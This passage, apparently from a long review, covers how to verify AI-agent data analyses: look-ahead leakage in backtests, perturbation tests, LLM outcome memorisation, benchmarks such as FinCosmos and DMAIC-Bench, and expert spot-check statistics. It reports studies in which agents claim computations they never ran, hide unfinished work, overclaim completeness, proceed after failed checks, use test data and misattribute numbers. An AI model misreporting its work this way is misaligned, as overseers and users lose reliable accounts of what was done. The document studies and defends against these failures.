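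The effect of a leak also depends on the model. The momentum rule doesn't use the centred features, so they cannot improve its results. But when it trades at the same day's opening price, the 20-day return it relies on includes the day on which it earns its profit. If daily returns are independent, one day's return has a correlation of only 1/√20, or about 0.22, with the 20-day total, but this is enough to add 5.41 to the Sharpe ratio. The LSTM gained less than the ridge regression from the large leaks. It was trained on at most 12,000 examples, once each, so it may not have learned to use the leaked information, and its smaller gain doesn't mean that neural networks resist leakage.

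Roth reports a similar pattern in a companion study of 2,047 datasets, most of them ordinary tables rather than time series. Roth measures performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Normalizing before the split changed the AUC by at most 0.005. Repeatedly checking models against the test data and keeping the best, a form of the search problem discussed earlier, raised it by 0.040.

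Normalization can leak information about the future that distorts the result. Suppose an agent rescales a share's price so that its lowest value between 2016 and 2024 is 0 and its highest is 1. A rule that sells when the rescaled price reaches 1 will then sell at the highest price of the period. A reviewer should therefore ask how much a leaked number could help predict the outcome, rather than rely on the name of the procedure.

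### The perturbation test

Look-ahead leakage has a property that makes it easier to test for than most statistical errors. If a script uses only the past, changing the future cannot change its earlier results. The perturbation test checks this directly:

1. Run the script on the original data and save every dated output, including the calculated features, forecasts and trades.
2. Pick a date T. Change every value that became available after T, and leave everything else as it was.
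3. Run the script again with the same random seed, so that chance cannot cause a difference.
4. Compare the outputs dated T or earlier. Any change proves that an output depended on later data.
5. Repeat with other dates.

If T is Wednesday in the earlier example and the later prices change from 110 and 115 to 90 and 85, the centred average for Wednesday changes from 105 to 95, which proves a leak. The trailing average stays at 100.

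Luo and colleagues applied this test to every trading signal before accepting it. They used artificial prices and changed each company's later prices by different multiples and amounts, because doubling every price would leave all rankings and most percentage changes unchanged and so hide a leak through them. They rejected a signal if any earlier output changed by more than 10⁻¹⁰. They also cut the data off at several dates and compared the results with those from the full data. This helps catch the wrap-around error, because cutting rows from the end changes which row position −150 refers to.

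The perturbation test doesn't require a known correct answer, and nobody has to read the code or understand the strategy to use it. A program can run it on thousands of scripts, so it is unusually well suited to checking analyses by AI agents.

### What the test misses

A change in the outputs proves a leak, but the test can also miss one. For example, it detects the feature that uses the next day's price on one trading day a month only if T falls on that day. With 20 randomly chosen dates, the chance of catching this leak is 1 − (20/21)²⁰, or 62 percent. With 60 dates it is about 95 percent. If the script runs quickly, the tester should try every date.

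Fonseca built 33 small pipelines with planted leaks, and a perturbation test at sampled dates missed 18 of them. Some leaks fell between the sampled dates. Others depended on a threshold, such as a rule that reacts only when tomorrow's price is above 120, and the altered price stayed on the same side of it. In a third group, the pipeline gave a future value an earlier date, and the outputs the test compared did not change. Fonseca designed these cases to be difficult, so the test would probably miss a smaller share of leaks in ordinary scripts.

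Changing later data to see whether earlier signals change can also miss a strategy that uses a day's closing price to trade at that day's opening price. If the data have one row per day, changing everything after Wednesday leaves Wednesday's closing price intact, so a signal that uses it to buy on Wednesday morning does not change. Zhang and colleagues checked for this error by replacing each day's high, low, close and volume with values available at the opening, and the US Sharpe ratio for 2024 fell by 35.35. A tester can also catch the error by recording the time each value became available, rather than only the day.

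The test can't detect leaks that are already in the data. If a database lists the corrected profit of £4 million under the original announcement date, the test treats it as old information and leaves it unchanged. If the failed companies are missing from the file, changing the remaining rows won't restore them. To check for these leaks, someone has to find out where the data came from, whether the supplier keeps the figures as first published, and whether the list of companies dates from the start or the end of the period.

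### From a test to a proof

Computer scientists faced a similar problem in security, where they wanted to be sure that a program's secret inputs could not affect its public outputs. A program has this property, called non-interference, if any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same public outputs, whatever the secret inputs are.

Fonseca recognized that freedom from look-ahead is the same property, with the future in place of the secrets. A pipeline is free of look-ahead if, for every date T, any two datasets that agree on everything available by T lead to the same decision at T. The perturbation test tries some of these pairs, but a proof has to cover all of them.

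Fonseca's checker does this without running the pipeline. It labels each value with the date its last input became available. When the pipeline combines values, the result takes the latest of their labels. Changing the date shown on a value doesn't change its label, so a false date inside the pipeline cannot hide a leak. The checker accepts a decision only if its label is no later than the date of the decision. The centred average for Wednesday includes Friday's price, so its label is Friday and the checker rejects a Wednesday decision that uses it. The trailing average is labelled Wednesday, so it passes.

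The checker caught all 33 planted leaks, but it also rejected 15 of 20 clean pipelines. One type of clean pipeline it rejected subtracts a future value from itself. The result is always zero, so nothing leaks, but the checker tracks only which values go into a calculation, not what the calculation does with them. The clean pipelines were designed to be difficult, so ordinary scripts should trigger fewer false alarms.

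No checker can determine for every possible program whether it uses information from the future. Fonseca proves that if a pipeline may use the data to calculate when a value becomes available, deciding whether it leaks is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which is impossible in general. The checker avoids this problem by accepting only pipelines whose availability dates do not depend on the data, which include most ordinary backtests.

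The proof applies only to pipelines written in Fonseca's small special-purpose language, so somebody would first have to translate an agent's Python script correctly. The checker also relies on the dates that come with the data. In tests on market data with correct availability dates, it rejected pipelines that used restated figures or included only surviving companies, but it would have accepted them if the dates had been wrong.

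### Agents that build their own backtests

Most tests of trading agents supply prepared data, which removes many opportunities for leakage. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has agents find their own data on the web. A language model plays an investor with a trading strategy in mind and reveals the strategy's details only when the agent asks. The investor also forbids the agent from using data from after a cutoff date. The agent must write a backtest and deliver the results.

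FinCosmos accepts a session only if the simulated investor is satisfied and the work passes 15 essential checks, most of which rely at least partly on programs. One check fails if any row of data is dated after the cutoff. Another requires every trade to be dated after the signal behind it, and every company figure to have been public by then.

The researchers tested four agents: Codex (running GPT-6.1 Sol), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5.5), Kimi Code (Kimi K3) and Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.8 Flash). They also tested Claude Opus 5.5 without tools. Each system attempted ten tasks three times, for 150 sessions in total, and FinCosmos accepted none. The table shows how the 120 agent sessions did on four main requirements.

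| Requirement | Sessions that met it | Sessions that met it and all those above |
|---|---|---|
| The strategy is the one the investor wanted | 25 | 25 |
| No data from after the cutoff | 55 | 15 |
| No trades before their signals | 63 | 14 |
| The delivered trades reproduce the reported returns | 0 | 0 |

None of the 120 sessions met the last requirement, but 95 had already failed the first by not delivering the strategy the investor wanted. On average, the agents raised only 54 to 64 percent of the details that the investor had not volunteered. Ten of the 25 sessions with the right strategy then failed the cutoff check, and only one of the remaining 15 traded too early. In these sessions, data collection caused failures much more often than the timing of trades did.

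Some of the 65 sessions that failed the cutoff check may not have used future data, because an agent that delivers nothing to check also fails. The model without tools failed both date checks in all 30 of its sessions, although it could not download any data. The 35 sessions that satisfied the simulated investor are more informative. In 15 of them, the agent had used data from after the cutoff or made trades before their signals, without the investor noticing.

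Passing the date checks does not rule out a leak either. The checks compare the dates of signals and trades, so a signal dated Wednesday could use a centred average that includes Friday's price and still pass if the trade took place on Thursday. FinCosmos would be stronger with a perturbation test of each agent's script.

FinCosmos accepted none of the 150 agent sessions, partly because of its rules. Nearly every session failed two strict checks on whether the files were complete, and without those checks two sessions would have been accepted. Each agent also had at most six turns of five minutes, and 70 percent of the turns ran out of time. But when two financial experts examined 60 sessions, they blamed the agent in 53, the simulated investor in three and the grading in four.

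The tasks were also possible to complete. Cao and colleagues gave Claude Code a memory that lasted between sessions and let it see its grades, and it eventually had a session accepted on each of the ten tasks, after a median of 34.5 attempts. Repeated attempts can teach an agent about a particular task as well as better habits, so this result does not show how Claude Code would do on a new task.

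### When the language model remembers the outcome

A script can pass every check on its data and code and still use information from the future, because the language model may have learned the outcomes from its training data. Suppose a researcher gives a model old news headlines and asks whether each company's share price will rise the next day. If the model was trained on later news, its predictions may reflect memorized outcomes rather than the headlines. The perturbation test cannot detect this because the information is in the model, not the dataset.

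*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a way to measure lookahead bias. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model, only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date. They asked whether the share price went up or down that day and told the model to answer "unknown" if it did not recall. The prompt contains no news, so a confident answer must come from training. Their measure is the sum of the probabilities the model assigns to "up" and "down".

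One example is Kodak, which announced on 28 July 2020 that it would receive a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients. Its share price rose by about 318 percent the next day. When asked about that day with no mention of the loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Across all companies, average recall was clearly above zero for the years before the model's training data ended in December 2023, then fell almost to zero.

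The model's leaning towards "up" or "down" predicted actual returns, with an estimate 3.53 standard errors from zero, even though the prompt contained nothing that could help with a forecast. This is strong evidence that the model had memorized some of the outcomes. Its confidence alone would not show this, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

To find out whether memory also affects forecasts from headlines, Gao and colleagues used a regression:

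actual return = a + b × forecast + c × recall + d × forecast × recall

If d is positive, the forecasts are more accurate for cases the model remembers. A forecast one step more positive, such as "positive" instead of "neutral", was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. When recall was one standard deviation higher, this difference was 0.067 points larger, or about a third. In a second application, where the model predicted companies' investment spending from transcripts of their calls with investors, the corresponding increase was about 12 percent.

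These figures have another possible explanation. A model is most likely to remember heavily covered events, and headlines about those events may also be more informative. Gao and colleagues respond that d was no longer statistically significant after the training data ended, as expected if memorization were the cause. But recall was close to zero for almost every case in that period, so those cases could show little about how forecasts vary with recall. The evidence that the model remembers outcomes is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much remembering them improves its forecasts.

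A researcher can hide the company's name and the date, which removes the easiest cues, but other details can still identify the event. For example, "A photography company will receive a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients" describes only Kodak. A model may also recognise a period from its general conditions, such as a sudden closure of offices and airports, and remember how the whole market moved next. According to Gao and colleagues, earlier research found that neither masking nor instructions to ignore later events reliably prevented recall. A researcher can at least test the masking by asking the model to name the company and date, and if it answers correctly, the masking has failed.

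Information from an agent's training data can affect its choices even when it makes no forecasts. For example, an agent asked in 2026 to design an investment strategy and test it on data from 2016 onwards may favour makers of AI chips because it learned in training how well they did. The strategy would then rely on hindsight, even if the script used only data available at each simulated date. Human analysts have the same problem, but a language model may have memorised facts about far more companies and dates.

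The most reliable solution is to test only on events after the model's training data ended, without letting the agent look up the outcomes on the web. This may leave little data. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, so a strategy with a true ratio of 0.68 would need (1.96/0.68)², or more than eight, years of data before its expected result was significant at the 0.05 level. Some researchers instead train models only on text written before a chosen date. Gao and colleagues mention one such model, but it has only 4 billion parameters, far fewer than Llama-3.3-70B, so its results may not carry over to stronger models.

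Forecasts outside finance can often be tested sooner. A retailer that has an agent predict next week's sales in 200 shops gets 200 outcomes every week. Outcomes from the same week are not independent, so the retailer should compare each week's average error across shops. It should also store each forecast with a time stamp before the week begins, so that neither the agent nor any person can change it later.

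## Does the written report match what the analysis did and found?

An analysis can pass every earlier check and still mislead readers if its written report describes it wrongly. In the FinCosmos tests, for example, no agent delivered trades that reproduced the returns it reported.

The most blatant way a report can misrepresent an analysis is to invent a result. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched models' answers for claims to have run a computation, and two experts confirmed ten cases in which the model had not run it. The search relied on particular wording, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

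Omissions are far more common. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares 5,115 agents' reports with their logs and finds that the reports mentioned 9.4 percent of the agents' actions on average. Most of these omissions are harmless, because readers don't need a list of every file an agent opened, but they do need to know about failed attempts and unfinished work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9 percent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 percent of these incomplete runs ended in a report that claimed the review was complete or did not disclose that it wasn't.

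A report can also overstate a real result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a plugin's startup with a stand-in for the real program. The test passed and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung when the user next tried it. Statistical reports make the same mistake when they describe an imprecise estimate as "no effect", as discussed earlier, or use causal language for an association. Suppose the tutored pupils who attended more sessions scored higher. The data would not establish that "each extra session raises scores", because keen pupils may both attend more and study more at home.

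### Carrying on after a failed check

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when the requirements for an analysis aren't met, using 97 tasks based on 15 industrial cases. DMAIC (define, measure, analyse, improve and control) is a quality-control method used in factories, with explicit rules about what must hold before each analysis. For example, engineers must check a measuring instrument before they analyse its readings. If its error accounts for more than 30 percent of the variation, or it can't distinguish at least five levels, the later analyses are invalid.

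If every check failed, an agent that always stopped would look careful. The researchers therefore made two versions of each of 40 decision points, one with data that fail the check and one with data that pass it. After a failure, the agent should stop or switch to a valid alternative.

The 13 models, which included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, took the right route in 92 percent of cases where the check passed and 19 percent of cases where it failed. No model exceeded 25 percent after a failed check. In 272 of the cases where the check failed, the agents reported the right diagnostic values, but they still took the wrong route in 201 of them. In 174 of those 201, the failed diagnostic comes before the forbidden analysis in the agent's record. One script can compute both, though, so the agent may not have seen the failure before it continued.

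The 19 percent comes from a strict rule that counts any forbidden computation as an error, even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. To find out what readers would be told, Peng and colleagues had three certified experts independently review 60 decisions by 11 of the agents, without knowing which agent had made each one. The check had failed in 40 of these and passed in 20. The experts judged that 18 of the 40 reports written after a failed check drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended a forbidden action. Weighting the results to represent all the failed checks that these agents reached gives an estimate of 47 percent, with an interval from 31 to 61 percent.

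The strict score overstates how often readers would be misled. Of the 32 sampled decisions scored as wrong after a failed check, 15 led to reports that withheld the invalid result or used an alternative the experts accepted. But 6 of the 20 reports written after a passed check also claimed too much.

Some of the reports contained the errors described above. One turned a comparison between machines into a claim about a system-wide cause, and another ruled out a cause because a test was not significant. In a third, the agent calculated a performance index of 0.60 and warned that the process was too unstable to treat as a single process, but then repeated the 0.60 in the project summary without the warning. A manager who reads only the summary would not see the problem, so a checker should compare the summary with the body of the report.

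Instructions about when to stop help some models and harm others. With a prompt stating that justified stopping counted as finishing the task, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy after failed checks rose from 23 to 79 percent, but its accuracy after passed checks fell from 82 to 67 percent. The other 12 models stayed below 50 percent after failed checks. A follow-up tested two models with an instruction to report any failed precondition and skip the analyses that depend on it. This raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy after failed checks from 19 to 44 percent with almost no loss of accuracy after passed checks, but it halved Astra's accuracy after passed checks, from 81 to 40 percent. Anyone who adds such an instruction should also test it on data that pass the checks.

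A more specific plan may work better. In 16 genetics tasks, the instructions stated each rule and exactly what was forbidden if a check failed. Three OpenAI models responded correctly to 62 of 72 failed checks. This fits the earlier advice to say in the plan what the agent should do if an assumption fails, although the genetics tasks also differed from the industrial ones in other ways.

The benchmark is stricter than much human practice. Only 16 of the 63 instrument studies in a private collection of real projects applied the five-level rule. Some tasks also asked for quantities ruled out by a failed check, so an agent that continued was partly following instructions. No people attempted the tasks, so there is no human score for comparison.

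### Hidden choices in AI-written papers

Luo and colleagues (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, the automated research systems described earlier, for four pitfalls, using a separate test for each. The systems had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes, a task the researchers invented so that neither system could have seen it in training.

| Pitfall | Test | Result |
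|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | The system picks four of 20 datasets without being told how hard they are | Agent Laboratory took the first four listed in 82 percent of runs. The easiest group made up 18 percent of The AI Scientist v2's choices, but 47 percent when it could see earlier best scores |
| Training on test data | The researchers flip 20 or 30 percent of the test labels, which caps honest accuracy at about 80 or 70 percent | Neither system trained on test data, but both sometimes replaced the data |
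| Misusing metrics | The system has two equally valid measures, and errors in the test data lower one more than the other | Neither system favoured the more flattering measure, but Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which came first in the prompt |
| Selecting by test score | The researchers reverse the test scores of five finished experiments | The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the worst training results in 49 percent of trials, up from 0. For Agent Laboratory, the rate rose from 1 to 10 percent |

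In the second test, three of The AI Scientist v2's 20 papers reported 100 percent accuracy, which was impossible on the data supplied. The system had used a subset of the data or generated its own. The papers did not always disclose this, so a reader with only the paper might doubt the score but have no way to find out what had happened.

The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash detected these flaws much better when it had the logs and code as well as the paper. It examined 200 projects for each pitfall, half of them flawed. With only the paper, it flagged 47 percent of the flawed projects and 44 percent of the sound ones. When it also had the logs and code, it flagged 78 percent of the flawed projects and 30 percent of the sound ones. The gain was largest for training on test data, where accuracy rose from 46 to 80 percent. Real flaws may be harder to find, because the researchers planted some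 of these by hand and told the model which pitfall to look for. They did not test human reviewers.

Newer systems still misreport their work, though the best do it much less often. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine models each write 15 papers on open scientific problems. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 the paper did not match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six models never passed.

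A single violation was enough to fail a paper, even one as small as claiming ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, including its own. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them. Claude passed 12 and GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, but both rated the papers by OpenAI's models as the most reliable. The ranking of the developers is therefore better supported than the exact pass rates.

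An agent's check on its own work can repeat the mistake it is meant to catch. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the launch script. It then built its completeness check from that script, so the check missed the four experiments and reported that 41 of 41 runs were finished.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

People often call such failures fabrication, but the word covers different things. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) counts undisclosed tuning on test data as fabrication, even if the agent really obtained every number it reports.

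Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked individual numbers in 18 of the *Into the Unknown* papers. Human annotators found 53 results without proper support. In 47 cases, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six had no source at all. After adjustment for how the researchers sampled the numbers, misattributed numbers made up about four in five unsupported results. In one paper, the agent reported a standard deviation from another experiment as its method's average error. In another, a result of 1.57 matched only a timer reading.

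Searching the files for each reported number is a poor check because it accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported results. The researchers' own program also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels next to it in the files. Of the 85 results it certified, the annotators could trace 78 to the right source. But most of the results it did not certify were traceable too, so a person should look at those before anyone calls them wrong.

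### Recomputing every number

Some checks need only the paper. The GRIM test looks for impossible averages. If 20 pupils have whole-number marks, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 72.43 cannot be right. The program statcheck recalculates p-values from the test statistics printed beside them, and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the psychology papers examined.

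With the data and code, a program can go further and recompute every number in the report. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) requires an agent to attach a short piece of code, called a recipe, to each number it writes. For the tutoring trial's 3-point difference, the recipe would load the scores, average each group and subtract. A program reruns the recipe on the original data and compares the result with the printed number. The agent must not write the answer into the recipe or alter the data.

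In one test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 revised 24 papers that contained 138 planted errors. Without any check, about three errors per paper remained. Offering the check as an optional tool made almost no difference, but when it ran automatically after every edit, no planted errors remained. This held even when the agent had instructions not to weaken the paper's main results. The researchers planted only errors that the recipes would expose, so the test shows that agents respond to the check, but not that the check catches every kind of error.

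A sample of errors that agents made on their own is more informative. People recomputed 122 numbers, chosen to include the most suspicious ones, and found 16 errors. The recipes caught 14 of them but also raised 27 false alarms. In both misses, the recipe correctly computed a slightly different quantity from the one in the sentence. In one, the agent wrote that there were 14 data series and the recipe also counted 14, but two were variants of others, so the right count was 12.

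Recomputing a figure checks the arithmetic but not whether the analysis chose the right quantity. In the earlier example where every pupil appeared twice in the class list, it would confirm the wrong p-value of 0.003. It would also pass the sentence "attending tutoring raises scores by 3 points", although 3 points is the effect of offering a place. Singh and Sharma (2026), in *From Question-First to Analyst-First*, acknowledge this limit in a business reporting system that withholds any figure more than 1 percent away from its recomputed value. PaperAnchor makes the choice of quantity easier to check by having the agent state in words what each recipe computes. A person can compare that statement with the sentence in the report, then confirm that the code matches the statement.

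### What to hand over

A finished report can't supply the evidence for these checks, so an analysis should come with the following materials.

| Item | What to include | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | The exact files, their source and date, and a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) | Confirm that the analysis used the right data |
| Code | Every step from the raw data to the reported numbers, with software versions and random seeds | Rerun the analysis and compare the model with the plan |
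| Full trace | All code, outputs, failed diagnostics and discarded attempts, with times | Find work that the report omits or misdescribes |
| Prompts | Every instruction, the other files the agent could read, and the model and settings | Look for slanted wording and repeat the run with a neutral prompt |
| Specifications tried | The number and results of all analyses of this dataset, across all sessions | Correct for the search and see whether the reported result is unusual |
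| Decision rule | A time-stamped rule from before the results, including what to do if an assumption fails | Work out the verdict independently of the agent's prose |

An agent may not provide adequate records even when asked. In *Into the Unknown*, the instructions listed the required files, but the files were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions. Missing items included plans written before the evaluation, logs of individual runs and records of attempted work. The software that runs the agent should therefore save the trace, prompts and times automatically, where the agent cannot edit them.

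Outsiders may still be able to check an analysis when its data are confidential. The organisation can keep the files, publish their checksum and run the checker's code itself. Similarly, the researchers in the futures-market study ran GPT-5.2's code on data the model never saw.

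## How much can expert spot-checks establish?

Even when good records make an analysis checkable, someone still has to check it. Miao and colleagues, who gave agents opposing beliefs, report that each analysis took an agent about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. A person needs about as long to check one. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) gave 22 professional analysts about 40 minutes each to check AI answers to simple data questions. The analysts completed 52 checks, averaging about 17 minutes each. At that pace, checking 10,000 analyses would take about 2,800 hours. At $100 an hour, each check would cost about 17 times as much as the analysis.

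Harder analyses take longer to check. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper on fundamental physics, warns that verifying an agent's workflow can become as difficult as writing it by hand. Most organisations will therefore check only a sample.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a retailer's agents produce 10,000 analyses a year, and a statistician checks 100 of them, chosen at random, and finds no flaws. If a share p of all the analyses is flawed, each check has a probability of 1 − p of finding nothing, so the probability that n checks all find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the flaw rate is the p at which this probability is 5 percent. If the flaw rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 random samples of this size would turn up no flaws.

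For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n. For 100 clean checks, it is 3 percent, or roughly 300 flawed analyses among the 10,000. The total number of analyses hardly affects the percentage. If the retailer had a million analyses, 100 clean checks would still give a bound of 3 percent, or 30,000 flawed analyses.

The bound rises quickly if the checks find any flaws. One flawed analysis in a sample of 100 raises it to 4.7 percent, and three raise it to 7.6 percent. To show that fewer than 1 percent of analyses are flawed, the statistician needs to check about 300 and find no flaws. A system with a true rate of 0.5 percent meets that standard, but she has only a 22 percent chance of finding no flaws in 300 of its analyses.

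Spot-checks are much better at exposing a bad system than at confirming a good one. If a fifth of the analyses are flawed, ten careful checks have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one flawed analysis. Agents have failed far more than a fifth of the hard tasks in several of the tests described earlier, so a first sample of ten or twenty is well worth the time.

The formula assumes that the statistician picks individual analyses at random. Opening ten projects and reading ten analyses in each is quicker, but analyses from one project often share the same data and the same mistakes. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, as in the earlier example with repeated runs. The 100 checks then carry as much information as 18 independent ones, and the bound is about 16 percent instead of 3 percent.

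### Allowing for missed flaws

So far we have assumed that the statistician notices every flawed analysis she checks. Suppose instead that she notices a share s of them, called her sensitivity. Each check then finds a flaw with probability p × s, and the bound becomes 3/(n × s). The table shows the highest flaw rate compatible with a sample in which she finds no flaws.

| Clean checks | Reviewer catches every flaw | Reviewer catches half | Reviewer catches a quarter |
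|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 12% | 24% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

If a fraction p of analyses are flawed and a reviewer recognizes a flawed analysis with probability s, her chance of catching at least one in n checks is 1 − (1 − p × s)ⁿ. For example, if 2 percent of analyses are flawed and she recognizes half of the flawed ones she checks, she has a 39 percent chance of catching at least one in 50 checks. A perfect reviewer would have a 64 percent chance.

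An organisation can estimate its reviewers' sensitivity by secretly adding analyses with planted errors to the sample. If reviewers catch 10 of 20, the 95 percent interval for their sensitivity runs from 30 to 70 percent. A cautious reader would use the lower figure, at which 100 checks that find no errors give an upper bound of 10 percent on the error rate. Planted errors can also be easier to find than real ones, in which case the estimated sensitivity would be too high.

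A second reviewer may help less than expected. If two reviewers each catch half the flaws, and do so independently, together they catch three quarters. But if the first misses a flaw because the report gives no sign of it, the second will probably miss it too. If reviewers cannot detect a certain kind of flaw at all, clean checks give no evidence about how common it is, no matter how many are done.

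Reviewers also raise false alarms. If a reviewer flags 10 percent of sound analyses, a sample of 100 will almost always contain flags, about ten on average even if every analysis is sound. Someone has to investigate each flag, which adds work and lowers the sensitivity of the check if the investigator wrongly dismisses a real flaw.

### Do experts agree on what is flawed?

Miao and colleagues had people with PhD-level statistical training review 40 of their agents' analyses, ten for each of the four disputed questions. Three reviewers judged whether each analysis contained a methodological error serious enough that its estimate should not be trusted. They did not know that an AI had written the analysis or which belief the agent held.

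A majority of reviewers passed 31 of the 40 analyses (78 percent), and the average reviewer passed 69 percent. Analyses from both sides of each question passed, so expert approval did not establish which conclusion was right. With only 40 analyses, the 95 percent interval for the majority pass rate is 62 to 88 percent.

The reviewers often disagreed. Miao and colleagues measured their agreement with Gwet's AC1, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

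AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An AC1 of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For pass-or-fail verdicts, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average pass rate. With π = 0.69, this is 0.43. The reviewers' average AC1 was 0.30, which implies that two reviewers gave the same verdict on about 60 percent of analyses.

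That is barely more than random verdicts would produce. Two people who each passed 69 percent of analyses at random would agree 57 percent of the time (0.69² + 0.31²), and a majority of three such people would pass 77 percent. Cohen's kappa, the more common measure of agreement, corrects for this 57 percent chance level and would be only about 0.06. These figures are approximate because they assume that all reviewers had the same pass rate.

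Miao and colleagues chose AC1 because kappa can be low when almost everything passes, even if reviewers nearly always agree. Suppose two reviewers each fail 5 of 100 analyses, with no overlap. They agree on the other 90, yet kappa is slightly negative, while AC1 is 0.89. AC1 better describes their overall agreement. But a spot-check is supposed to find flawed analyses, and the low kappa is a useful warning that the reviewers don't agree on which ones are flawed.

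The agreement may be low because the 40 analyses were of similar quality, which would leave few differences for the reviewers to agree on. Or the reviewers may have noticed different problems or had different standards for a "major" error. It's impossible to tell from the study, because nobody knows which analyses were flawed. Either way, the 78 percent is a weak estimate of how many were sound, and a single expert's verdict on one analysis deserves little weight.

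The team also gave an AI reviewer, GPT-5.4 in Codex, the same question and information. It passed 86 percent of all 160 analyses, and the rate was almost identical in three repetitions. On the 40 analyses that people had reviewed, it agreed with the human majority on 28, or 70 percent. Random verdicts with similar pass rates would agree on more than 60 percent, so the comparison provides little evidence that the AI reviewer was accurate.

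Both kinds of reviewer saw only a structured summary of the outcome, sample, controls, model and method of inference. This resembles what a journal reader sees, but it would not reveal a faulty merge or a dropped row. Experts with the code and data might have found more errors and agreed more often.

Expert ratings also revealed little about results in a much larger study of human work. In *Same data, different analysts* (Gould, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), 174 teams analysed one of two ecological datasets to find out either whether blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings or how grass cover affects eucalyptus seedlings. Other researchers rated the methods without seeing the results. Analyses with results far from the average were no more likely to get poor ratings than those close to it.

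This means that a reader can't rely on peer review to filter out outlying answers. It doesn't prove that the ratings were useless, because an unusual result is not necessarily wrong. However, *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, another study with many analysts, cites a reanalysis of the red-card project in which teams whose peers had more confidence in them got more similar results.

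### How people check an agent's work

Gu and colleagues watched their 22 participants check answers that OpenAI's Code Interpreter produced in 2023. In 39 of the 52 checks, the answer contained an error. Participants noticed a possible problem in 34 checks, but at least four of those were on correct answers, so they saw nothing wrong in at least nine of the 39 checks with flawed answers.

That puts their sensitivity at no more than 77 percent, and noticing a problem was not the same as correctly confirming it. The conditions were also favourable. They had been warned in a practice task that the AI makes mistakes, the researchers had prepared a table of the data after each major step, and the questions needed only counts and averages. Errors in a regression are likely to be harder to spot.

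In 41 of the 52 checks, participants began by reading the AI's explanation or code to see what it had done. They often turned to the data only after something looked wrong. Relying on the AI's account of its work can mislead. For example, one question asked how many items bought in November had been returned, meaning distinct products, but the AI counted units. A participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, then approved the answer because it matched.

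Participants found other errors by looking at the data. In a task about the five best-rated Nivea products, the AI searched for the brand "Nivea" and missed "Nivea Men". One participant, who had started with the AI's procedure, noticed the second brand in the data tables. Gu and colleagues recommend that analysts form their own expectations and compare the output with them.

Seeing an AI's answer first can also bias the checker. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 77 percent of people adopted the AI's suggestion when it was right, and 61 percent adopted it when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of the task without seeing the AI's answers did not show the same pattern of overreliance. The tasks were general rather than statistical, but this method is easy to apply to a statistical report. Before opening the report, a reviewer can work out how many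 pupils should be in the sample, or which variables the treatment could have affected.

*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Irger and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten scientists who study how cells are arranged in tissue. Each spent about an hour working on their own data with Claude Science, Anthropic's agent for scientific analysis, running on Claude Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. The researchers classified 209 moments when a participant could inspect a result. Participants only glanced at the result in 104 cases, inspected it closely in 75, returned to it in 22, and went on without looking in 8.

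Participants relied mostly on images, which they consulted 101 times, compared with 31 times for the code. Claude Science also has a built-in AI reviewer that comments on possible errors. Participants consulted its comments 18 times, but only glanced at them 13 of those times.

Images suited these scientists because they knew the tissue. One knew that an antibody had run out during the experiment, and so recognised that a quality warning was correct. No statistician could have learned this from the data. But their knowledge could also lead them to explain away an error. Another participant attributed unusually large cells to the tissue, when they came from the agent's unsuitable method for finding cell boundaries.

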